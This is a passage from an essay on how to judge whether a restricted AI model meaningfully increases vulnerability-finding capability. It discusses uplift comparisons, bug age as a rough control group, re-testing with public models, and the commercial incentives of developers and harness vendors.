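A published discovery shows that one configuration, with the people who ran it, could find a particular bug. A completed disclosure table like the one proposed earlier would also show roughly what the search cost. Neither shows what those people would have found without the model, or what anyone else could do with it. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that early users thought such models might still need considerable human expertise, so results from a developer's own specialists may not carry over to novices.

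A bug's age is a rough substitute for a control group. The OpenBSD flaw went unreported for 27 years, which suggests that experts with older tools were unlikely to find it in any given year. But nobody knows how many experts examined that code, and an attacker who found the flaw might have kept it secret.

If a public model re-finds a bug that a restricted model found, using a harness the actor could obtain and no hints about the bug or its location, the restricted model adds little for that bug and that actor. If the public model fails, the reason may only be too few attempts or a poor harness. A few successes on disclosed bugs aren't enough to conclude that the restricted model adds little overall.

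Commercial interests affect which of these comparisons get published. A developer benefits from describing its model as uniquely capable when selling access, and from stressing how much rival models can do when a government wants to restrict its model. Anthropic made both arguments in 2026. Both can be true, because Mythos Preview's hardest exploits are very different from the minor flaws in the Amazon report, but each argument suited the company at the time. Companies that sell harnesses, such as AISLE, benefit from the conclusion that the system matters more than the model. Neither group has much reason to pay for a trial that might find a small effect, so governments will probably have to commission this work, as AISI did with the RAND study.
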